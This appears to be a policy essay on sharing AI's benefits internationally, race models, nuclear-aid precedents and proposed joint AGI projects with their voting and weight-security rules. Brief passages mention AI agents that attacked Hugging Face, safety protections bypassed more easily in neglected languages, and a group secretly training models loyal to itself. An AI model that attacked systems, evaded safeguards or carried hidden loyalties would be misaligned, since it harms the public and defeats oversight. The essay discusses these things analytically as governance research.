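African governments called for a $60 billion fund in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in Kigali in April 2025. The fund, twenty times the size of Guterres's target, would pay for computing infrastructure, African AI companies, research and skills. The UN's financing report also found growing demand for help with national strategies, digital public services and start-ups.

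Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, conclude that poorer countries mainly want a place in the AI economy and control over AI for their own development. They think these aims have had very little influence on decisions so far. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of participation in seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that the G7 countries had joined all seven and 118 countries had joined none.

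Governments don't always want what their citizens would choose. A minister may prefer a national data centre to cash for farmers, partly because the data centre brings the minister more public credit. Still, a scheme that offers only cheap subscriptions would leave out most of what these governments have asked for. O'Keefe's idea of putting recipients "in the driver's seat" would probably lead to more spending on infrastructure and local companies than if the leading states decided alone.

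### Would markets do it anyway?

Critics can fairly say that AI is spreading without help. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. The leading chatbots have free versions and work in most countries, and prices have fallen. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. These trends are a good argument against spending aid on subscriptions for people in well-connected cities.

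It is much less convincing for people whom companies have little reason to serve. A UN scientific panel warned in July that uneven adoption could worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). The panel's later brief, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, found that access alone does not ensure that a country benefits. Models perform substantially worse in many neglected languages, and in some of them users can bypass safety protections more easily. Paying native speakers to test and adapt models would therefore make the models safer and more useful. The brief also found documented benefits from applications built for particular tasks in health and agriculture, which a country can adopt without its own frontier model.

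The same objection applies to the American programme. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If a wealthy Gulf state buys an American data centre a few months sooner because its paperwork got priority, very little has been shared. Governments should have to show what their support added to a deal.

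### Would anyone pay?

Rich countries have a poor record of keeping aid promises. The UN asks them to give 0.7 percent of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave more than that. AI companies answer to shareholders and need money for their next models. The politics have also become harder. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He would probably object to an international levy too.

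Donors can also gain from benefit sharing, as its defenders point out. Export loans create customers, and shared tools against cyberattacks or epidemics protect the donor too. Leading states therefore have good reason to share products they want to sell, but much less reason to give up cash, chips or votes in a fund. The forms of sharing that donors find easiest tend to give recipients the least control.

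A levy may be more feasible than it sounds, because the United States already has a similar arrangement, under which it takes a quarter of the proceeds when Nvidia sells H200 chips to China. On $12 billion of sales, that would raise $3 billion, enough to meet Guterres's target. China has ordered few of these chips so far, and the money goes to the US government. But the arrangement shows that a government can collect a share of AI revenue when it wants to, so persuading it to send any of the money abroad is the harder problem.

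### Could sharing become a means of coercion?

A country that runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign model would struggle if the supplier withdrew it. The supplier's government could threaten to cut off access to win UN votes or trade concessions. Dennis and colleagues also describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that other countries would otherwise have been able to buy freely, then offer to ease the restriction in return for something else.

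*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes an American rule that added licence requirements for five countries in November, days before the export programme opened for applications. Two of the five, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of China's new organisation (*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, China Economic Review, 2026). The rule may have had nothing to do with their membership, but a government in either country could reasonably conclude that it should not depend on one supplier.

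Having two suppliers gives a recipient some bargaining power, although Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that rivalry between the United States and China will force poorer countries to choose a side. They suggest that a large market such as India could negotiate terms that other countries might then use. An agreement could also require suppliers to give a year's notice before ending a service, or let an independent panel decide whether they have good reason to end it. Recipients could keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, though it would be worse than the best closed model.

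Each of these protections has a drawback for the donor. Cash already paid and weights already downloaded are the safest benefits for a recipient worried about coercion, but the donor cannot take them back if the recipient breaks the agreement.

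## Would shared benefits keep states in the agreement or help them leave it?

Shared benefits give a state a reason to stay in an agreement, but some also help it build advanced AI alone. An engineer trained with foreign aid to work on crop forecasts can later work on a prohibited model. A donor therefore has to compare a benefit's value to a member with its value to a state that has left.

### What a benefit has to be worth

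Suppose, using invented figures, that a state outside the agreement has a 20 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, such as a lead in advanced AI, and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 300. Its expected payoff is 20 − 30 = −10. Inside the agreement, it gives up the prize, its risk of disaster falls to 4 percent, and it receives benefits worth s. Its expected payoff is then s − 12, which is better than −10 if s is more than 2, so it will join if the benefits exceed that amount.

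A government that worries less about AI will want more shared benefits. If it believes the risks are 4 percent outside the agreement and 2 percent inside it, s has to exceed 14.

Now suppose the first government joins and receives chips and training that would raise its chance of winning after leaving to 35 percent. Leaving would then be worth 35 − 30 = 5, so s must exceed 17 to keep it in the agreement.

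| Risk of disaster outside and inside | Chance of the prize outside | Expects outside | Expects inside | s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 4% | 20% | −10 | s − 12 | 2 |
| 4% and 2% | 20% | 8 | s − 6 | 14 |
| 10% and 4% | 35% | 5 | s − 12 | 17 |
| 4% and 2% | 35% | 23 | s − 6 | 29 |

If a donor offered benefits worth 10, the first government would sign the agreement, collect the chips and training, and then do better by leaving. For each percentage point that shared assets add to a state's chance of winning alone, donors would have to offer 1 more in benefits to keep it in the agreement. Beliefs about risk matter about as much. Convincing the sceptical government that the risks were 10 and 4 percent would cut the benefits needed to keep it in from 14 to 2, so good evidence about the dangers could save donors a great deal of money.

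The example assumes that the state's own choice changes the risk. If the other members would hold back even if it left, the state would face a 4 percent risk either way, and s would have to exceed 20 to keep it in the agreement. China could not count on the United States to hold back if China did not. A small country could count on others' restraint, but it has so little chance of winning the prize that modest benefits might still be enough to keep it in.

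### Why rivals take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the risk of disaster when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

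A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the team's safety level. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n for n teams. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

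With μ at 1, five fully hostile teams have an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity would reduce that chance to 60 percent, and merging them into two fully hostile teams would reduce it to 50 percent. Doing both would eliminate the risk. Sharing benefits would lower enmity, since a state that expects part of the winner's gains has less to fear from losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

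Their most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. For two fully hostile teams (μ = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent when nobody knows any team's capability, but 67 percent when each team knows its own capability or everyone's. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later model in which information about rivals has two opposing effects on risk, partly because states may discover that they are far apart. Inspectors could limit the danger by reporting whether a state is complying without revealing how advanced its best models are.

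The 2013 model helps show why enmity matters, but it can't show whether an agreement would last. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can reward a rival for restraint or punish it for cheating.

### Paying a rival with knowledge

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a race between two states, one of which leads by some number of discoveries. In each period, either state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Each discovery has some immediate value and a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. After that, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every later period.

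The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, partly because the leader has already tested what it shares.

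Whether the deal holds depends on the gap. In one calculation, Stafford and Trager give each state a 40 percent chance of a discovery in any period it does research, and each discovery a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough:

- When the laggard is one discovery behind, it breaks the deal, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- When it is two behind, both sides keep the deal.
- When it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

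They call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and a great deal depends on the breakthrough. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up the race without a deal. If they are worth too much, the two sides will not reach a deal, however far apart they are. When they cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader would not share at any distance from the laggard, because it had less to lose by racing.

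Paying a laggard to stay out of the race can fail in cases where sharing knowledge with it would work. If the leader pays the laggard to stand still, the gap between them grows until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard expects this and plans to resume racing shortly before the payments stop, so the leader plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning works back to the beginning, so they never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard can always return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which cash works and knowledge sharing doesn't.

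A recipient that can't leave the agreement has no way to hold the donor to its promise. This complicates the earlier example, in which a greater ability to leave only increased what it took to keep a state in.

Some deals in the model also survive when one side cannot observe the other. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still prefer to comply when accidents would do great damage or the breakthrough is far off. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share one discovery at fixed intervals. But such a deal may collapse if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, because the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

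In the model, the laggard has to accept that its rival will win, which is a lot to expect. Stafford and Trager also leave open how real governments would measure a "unit" of knowledge, though they suggest handing over all research up to a certain date.

The model gives little reason to expect a deal between the United States and China. Ordinary AI is already very valuable, and the best Chinese AI systems are only months behind the American ones, so China has a strong reason to keep going. A deal would be more likely if both governments feared accidents more.

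Sharing can also start a race. Dennis and colleagues warn that a lagging state may think it has a chance of winning if shared technology narrows the gap. In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A donor would therefore do better to share finished applications, such as tools for diagnosing disease, than methods that help a rival catch up at the frontier.

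### What happened with nuclear assistance

Governments have tried a bargain like this with nuclear technology, and scholars disagree about how it worked. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, had this effect. Fuhrmann's research uses records of cooperation agreements between pairs of countries. He assembled more than 2,000 of these, signed between 1950 and 2000, for *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*.

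In a 2014 paper, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's aid programme, known as technical cooperation. They found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to proliferate, according to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs.

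These findings are plausible, because the training and equipment lower the cost of a weapons programme. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, which may explain some of the correlation.

Nicholas Miller thinks the danger of nuclear energy programmes leading to weapons is overstated. He counts 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Only five countries started a weapons programme after starting an energy programme, and only Argentina had a power reactor running by the time it did so.

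Miller then compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.25 percent for those without. When he also counted reactors under construction, the result reversed, with 0.51 percent for countries with energy programmes and 0.20 percent for the others. But wealthy industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to build bombs. Once he allowed for wealth and industry, he found no clear effect of energy programmes.

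Among countries that did seek weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

Given the size of Miller's samples, the 0.17 percent represents only one weapons programme and the 0.51 percent only four. Leaving out Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, substantially weakens the apparent link. Miller acknowledges that his tests might miss a real effect, though he thinks a large one is unlikely.

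Miller and Fuhrmann also measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They may have gained some expertise without coming to depend on foreign suppliers, whereas countries with working reactors usually do depend on them. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Sanctions could therefore threaten a country's electricity supply, and foreign intelligence agencies could watch its reactors.

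Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller, arguing from the case of Yugoslavia that civilian cooperation can "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build nuclear weapons. One country is weak evidence for a general rule, but the case is a reason not to assume that all assistance adds to a state's military capacity.

Aid can also bring countries into a treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whom Stafford and Trager cite, found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. Fuhrmann's 2009 study also found that treaty members were less likely to start weapons programmes, though governments that don't want weapons are probably more willing to join.

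On balance, the nuclear evidence supports sharing benefits with conditions. It gives more reason to worry about help with the sensitive steps, and about expertise a country can use without its supplier, than about electricity generated from imported fuel.

### What carries over to AI

A country that depends on foreign computing power could lose access to it by leaving the agreement, much as a country that depends on foreign reactor fuel could lose its supply. Advanced chips have even fewer suppliers than fuel rods. Hosting the chips in a known data centre would also make secret AI development harder, as Miller argues civilian reactors do for secret weapons programmes.

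A reactor stops without new fuel, whereas a chip keeps working for years and a downloaded model never wears out. Nuclear suppliers could also provide reactors while withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted proposed sales of such technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. AI has no equally clear dividing line, because the same chips can run a hospital's software and train a prohibited model.

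A state that leaves the agreement could also move faster than one seeking nuclear weapons, and might finish a prohibited training run before the loss of future benefits had much effect. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to remote access and hosted computing than to donated chips or model weights.

### Safeguards against leaving

The simplest safeguard is to share something the donor can switch off. The table compares this with three alternatives.

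| Safeguard | What a state keeps if it leaves | What the donor can withhold | What the recipient has to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable remote access to models | Skills and saved outputs | All further use, immediately | Sudden loss of a service it relies on |
| Chips hosted abroad | Skills, and any models or data it has copied | All further computing time | Loss of access, or a host that inspects its work |
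| Staged transfers | Everything delivered so far | Later stages | A donor that stops halfway |
| A deposit lost on breach | Nothing from the deposit | The deposit | An unfair finding that it broke the rules |

Remote access to a donor's models adds less to a state's ability to race alone than other shared benefits do, though the state could still distill the models by training its own on their outputs. In Stafford and Trager's terms, remote access resembles cash more than shared knowledge. A recipient that only uses the donor's models may fall further behind, until the donor has little reason to keep providing access.

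Hosted chips leave the recipient in a stronger position because its engineers can build their own models and take copies home. The donor keeps the hardware and could restrict it to running finished models, if verification improves enough to enforce the restriction. Placing the chips in a third country that both sides trust would make it harder for the donor to cut off access over an unrelated dispute.

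Staged transfers are attractive at first, when each side has risked little, but become less effective as they continue. Suppose the chips in the earlier example arrive in three instalments, each adding five percentage points to the state's chance of winning alone. To keep the state in the agreement, the benefits still to come must be worth more than 7 after the first instalment, 12 after the second and 17 after the third. The donor would then have no chips left to withhold, so it would need to keep providing something else, such as repairs, newer chips or access to better models.

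A deposit works the opposite way, by making it expensive to leave. If the state would lose a deposit worth 10, the benefits needed to keep it in would fall from 17 to 7. Poor countries could not afford a large deposit, but donors could pay into an account in a recipient's name and release the money over several years. A neutral trustee would have to hold the money, and an independent panel would have to decide whether there had been a breach. Otherwise the recipient would only have another promise from the donor.

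### The fear of being cut off

Making benefits easy to withdraw also makes them less valuable to the recipient. If the state in the example thought there was a 50 percent chance of the donor cutting it off for no good reason, the promised benefits would have to be worth more than 34 instead of 17. The threshold would also be 34 if the state could keep half the benefits after leaving. A donor that can withdraw all the benefits may therefore have to offer as much as one that lets recipients keep half.

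Dennis and colleagues note that a withdrawn benefit can leave a country worse off than if it had never received one. They also warn against conditions that stop recipients from developing competing models or require them to use only the donor's cloud service. Those conditions would make leaving the agreement harder but would also give a recipient good reason to refuse the offer.

For most small and medium-sized countries, the best combination is probably hosted computing, remote access, and money held by a trustee. The donor could suspend the computing quickly after a serious breach, while payments would continue until the panel had ruled. This would not satisfy a country that wants technological independence, but donors could meet part of that demand by helping it adapt open-weight models.

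### Sharing as a strategy

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) argues that the United States should consider sharing AI's benefits out of self-interest. Sharing could persuade states to join a coalition for safe AI development, as in O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. It could also protect an American lead, giving developers time to slow down and do more safety work. For example, the United States might offer rivals AI for defending against biological weapons if they stopped certain high-risk development and did not steal American model weights.

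To limit the danger, Justen suggests that the United States could share models built for one task, restrict how fast they run, or offer general models one to three generations behind its best. That last offer has lost much of its value now that open-weight models are so close to the best closed ones. A supplier would have to offer models much closer to the frontier, along with the computing power to run them.

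Justen also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Subsidised access to a model barely changes the balance of power between two countries, while sharing model weights or granting a veto over how the leading country uses its best systems could change it a great deal. Justen thinks benefits alone might not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China could fear that the United States would break its promise once it was far ahead, and might attack American data centres to prevent that.

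An ordinary donor keeps its promises partly because it will need other countries' cooperation later. A country whose AI gave it overwhelming military and economic power might need very little from anyone, so treaties, deposits and concern for its reputation might no longer be enough to make it keep its promises. Justen acknowledges this problem, which is serious for any deal in which one country gives up the race, but does not solve it.

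Paying states to stop developing AI can also encourage them to start or expand programmes before negotiations so that they are offered more. If the state in the example first raised its chance of winning from 20 to 25 percent, the benefits needed to bring it into the agreement would rise from 2 to 7. Donors could discourage this by basing payments on population or need instead of the size of a country's AI programme, but such a formula would offer too little to the few states whose restraint matters most.

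For those states, Justen's suggestion of small, reversible steps looks more promising than a large payment. China could halt part of its programme without dismantling it, then restart if the United States broke the agreement. The MIRI draft would remove that option by requiring a departing state to give up or disable its larger clusters. Because China is so close to the frontier, its government would be unlikely to accept that rule unless the United States accepted matching limits on its own development.

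## What would a joint AI project do, and who would control it?

The agreements described so far would leave each country's developers competing under common rules. In a joint project, several states would own or govern an AI programme together. Its effect on competition would depend mainly on what private companies could still do. If states shared only safety research, companies could go on building what they liked. A shared laboratory could build frontier models while companies continued to build their own. If the joint project were the only developer allowed to build frontier models, it would replace companies in that work.

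### Sharing research or access

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, describe two of the lighter forms in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Their AI Safety Project would resemble CERN or ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. It would have its own chips and engineers, and leading developers would let its researchers study their models.

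Companies might refuse to give researchers access to their models, because a researcher with enough access could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues answer that many tests need only ordinary user access, and that research on a model's internal workings may not need the newest model. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that answer, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, so Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments.

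Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike these locks, which don't make a bomb more powerful, some safety research could make AI more capable, so even a project limited to safety would have to decide what to keep secret.

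Ho and colleagues also propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop advanced models and distribute them to countries that companies serve badly. Governments and companies would run it together, as they do the vaccine alliance Gavi. It could make access conditional on safety rules and give defenders early use of new models. However, a model good enough to protect computer networks could probably attack them too, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some states. Ho and colleagues doubt that it would help poor countries more than other development spending would.

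### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban elsewhere

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of valuable work. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside the laboratory, and national regulators would supervise runs above a lower threshold. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

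MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Its researchers would look for designs that match those models but that people can understand and prove safe. They would slowly build more capable models only after finding such designs. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so MAGIC would at first nearly halt the development of more capable models while it did this research.

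The joint project's first products would be scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Members could share the results at almost no cost. The laboratory's sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, and its staff would work in separate groups and accept limits on their later jobs. Few people would see the most advanced research, even though many countries would join the ban. *Taking control* adds an emergency system for stopping training runs and withdrawing models, with regular drills to time both.

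Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans and then turning them into a treaty. They leave aside whether governments would agree to this, and they give no funding formula or voting rule. The lack of a voting rule is a serious gap, because whoever decided that a model was safe enough to expand would control the only frontier AI in the world.

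### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield, who also devised the Secure Chips Agreement, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and their level of access depends on what they contribute. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

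The partnership would begin with a pilot training run. Governments would commit money and order the next generation of chips in advance, because other buyers would already have ordered the current one. Companies would then build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it, with risk assessments and tests throughout. If the pilot went well, members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and another run.

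Members could use the finished model through a central service, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model and sell access. Inspectors would check that licensees did not copy the model or train it to do something dangerous, much as nuclear inspectors check that power stations do not divert enriched uranium.

Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private frontier development would remain legal, and other developers could join the project, train smaller models or build on the project's models. For a company that could not buy the chips, though, the effect might be similar to a ban.

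He considers giving every member a veto, an equal vote or a vote weighted by its contribution, but expects the United States to reject all three because it could be outvoted or the project could become deadlocked. The American government would therefore make the decisions after consulting its allies, which could withdraw if they objected. But an ally that withdrew after paying for a cluster would leave it behind in the United States.

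### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill wants to give the allies firmer rights. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out his plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought describes most of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) as work in progress that it doesn't plan to take further. MacAskill is sure that many of his details are wrong, but he gives enough of them for others to check how the plan would work.

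He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people. The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI, and would eventually build superintelligence. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 percent and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning countries that don't do unapproved frontier training or attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would have no vote.

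Votes would be proportional to shares. Ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States alone, or any four other founders together, could block a major decision.

The two-thirds vote might be a weak check on the United States, because the draft treaty doesn't specify how to count shares. If all shares counted, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, which is nearly everything the other founders own. But if only shares with votes counted, and nobody had yet bought any of the 23 percent, it would hold 52 of at most 77 votes, or at least 67.5 percent, enough to pass a measure alone. The allies' main protection would be the rule on founders, which would require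 the United States to persuade five of them, although several depend on it for their defence.

If the technology allows, the founders would also each hold a piece of the encrypted weights, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. One standard method splits up the key. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three founders should be able to recover it. The project draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each founder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two founders can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One founder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. In practice, the project would use much larger numbers and, to require six founders, a curve that takes six points to determine.

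The same rule would let six allies unlock the weights without the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Encryption also protects the weights less when the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt them, and half of the chips would be on American soil. MacAskill would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. This might deter a gradual takeover, but a government prepared to seize a data centre could try to disable its kill switch first.

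| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins the ban, perhaps led by the United States and China | The United States, democratic allies and leading companies | Nine founders; other countries, including China, and large companies may buy shares |
| Votes | No rule proposed | The United States decides after consulting others | By shares; major decisions also need six founders |
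| Funding | Member states, with no formula | Governments, companies and investors | Members and companies, through shares |
| Location | A neutral country, such as Singapore | The United States | Half of the computing in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Who holds the weights | The laboratory | The project, and possibly licensed bodies in member countries | The founders, in encrypted pieces |
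| What private firms may still do | Train models below 10^24 FLOP and build narrow systems | Train smaller models or join the project | Work for the project, train below 10^27 FLOP, or seek approval for more |
| What non-members receive | No promised benefits, and restrictions on buying AI chips | No promised benefits; perhaps evidence about safety | In good standing: limited model access, trade, a share of profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Otherwise: exclusion from AI trade |

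MacAskill's proposal is by far the most generous to outsiders. He would divide half of the 10 percent equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $100 billion and 190 countries took part, a country of 20 million people would receive about $39 million. That is close to the $50 million a year in the earlier aid example, and no donor would have to approve it each year.

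### Would pooling slow the race?

Merging companies would remove some of the pressure they put on one another to hurry. But in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that the effect would be large. Governments could restrain several companies through regulation, and competing companies have reasons to expose one another's mistakes and publish safety research.

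China's response is harder to predict. Suppose that the United States is 24 months from some dangerous capability and China is 30 months away. If the United States merged its developers and this cut its time by a quarter, to 18 months, its lead would grow from 6 months to 12, leaving more time for safety work. If China then did the same with equal success, it would need 22.5 months. The American lead would shrink to 4.5 months, and both countries would have the capability sooner than if neither had merged its developers.

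A merger could also make rivals more hostile. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, when μ is 1, three teams with an enmity of 0.6 have a 44 percent chance of disaster. Merging two of them would cut that to 17 percent if enmity stayed the same. But if the merger made the two remaining teams fully hostile, the chance would rise to 50 percent.

MacAskill proposes a project with training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it could build a decisive lead and slow down at critical moments. He accepts that AGI would arrive earlier as a result. This is risky because the project might not slow down when it needed to. Hadshar and Davidson point out that pausing may be politically harder for a government that has justified the project as a way to beat China.

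Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that American policy could provoke it into doing so. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

Including China would address the problem more directly. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that China could help lead MAGIC, while Belfield would exclude it because of the risk of espionage. MacAskill would let China buy shares, and to make that easier he leaves Taiwan out of the founding members, despite its importance to the chip supply. Under his plan, the United States could still run the project from day to day, and China would lack the consent rights that a founder such as New Zealand would have.

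Rendall and colleagues note that an international monopoly would face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. China could object to MacAskill's plan on similar grounds.

### Concentration of power

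A single project would have no Western competitor able to judge its work or expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell good products cheaply, and its managers would probably work closely with the president. Hadshar and Davidson fear that a small group could use such a project to seize permanent control, perhaps by training models secretly loyal to the group. This is the main reason they tentatively conclude that one Western project would probably be worse than several.

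A project could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt its model and compete to sell it, as Belfield's licensed bodies might. Its founders could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson answer that a powerful project could abandon these limits, because they would depend on policy. A company cannot remove its competitors so easily.

MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but he mainly compares it with a project run by the American government alone. Giving eight allies a say in major decisions would be an improvement on that. He acknowledges that his project would still concentrate power more than having several well-regulated companies would. The case for it therefore depends heavily on whether the American government would otherwise take over frontier AI by itself.

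MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also recommends starting with an interim arrangement. An interim arrangement avoids settling everything before people understand the technology. But by the time the founders renegotiated, the United States might have gained so much from AGI that its allies had little left to bargain with.

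The allies in Belfield's proposal would have even less protection, because they could only complain or leave. He argues that having to explain plans to several governments would still discourage secret or reckless decisions. MAGIC's membership might be broad enough to prevent one country from taking over, but nobody can tell without a voting rule.

### Keeping the weights safe

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several companies and could spend more on each. It would also be a more valuable target, and Hadshar and Davidson expect China to try harder to steal from it. They note that a very large project could have as many vulnerable buildings and employees as the companies it replaced. They still think it would be harder to steal from overall, especially for criminals and weaker states.

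The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Hausenloy and colleagues nevertheless cite it as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret, since about 130,000 people worked on it. Belfield mentions several American spies and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who was perhaps the project's most important spy. For security, Belfield ranks an allied project below a purely national one but above private companies.

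Strict security would also make the work less attractive. Belfield describes windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, and vetting that covers finances and sexual preferences. Companies are unlikely to accept such conditions unless the government imposes them on their competitors too.

The three designs would be safest at different stages. MAGIC's isolated computers would protect a model well during research, and might have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face from reaching the internet. But customers cannot use a model on an isolated network. Belfield's central service would keep the weights in one place while people used them, whereas giving every member a copy would create more places to steal them from. MacAskill's encrypted pieces would protect stored weights against a thief or a single disloyal founder, but the machines running the model would still need strong security.

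### Would the United States and its companies join?

Belfield thinks cost could persuade the US government to take part in a joint project. In 2024 he estimated that a frontier cluster might cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which would strain even the largest companies. MacAskill expects a single training run to cost $1 trillion by then. Investors in MacAskill's proposed project would have to cover the 10 percent given away, so the United States would pay about $58 billion of every $100 billion and the other founders about $17 billion between them. This would save the US government money only if it was going to build AGI itself, and it can leave the cost to private investors as long as they are willing to pay.

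The allies could also offer chips, energy and skilled people. MacAskill suggests they might threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or set up a rival project. Belfield doubts that a rival project would be very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection. MacAskill accepts that such threats are far outside current politics, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence over it.

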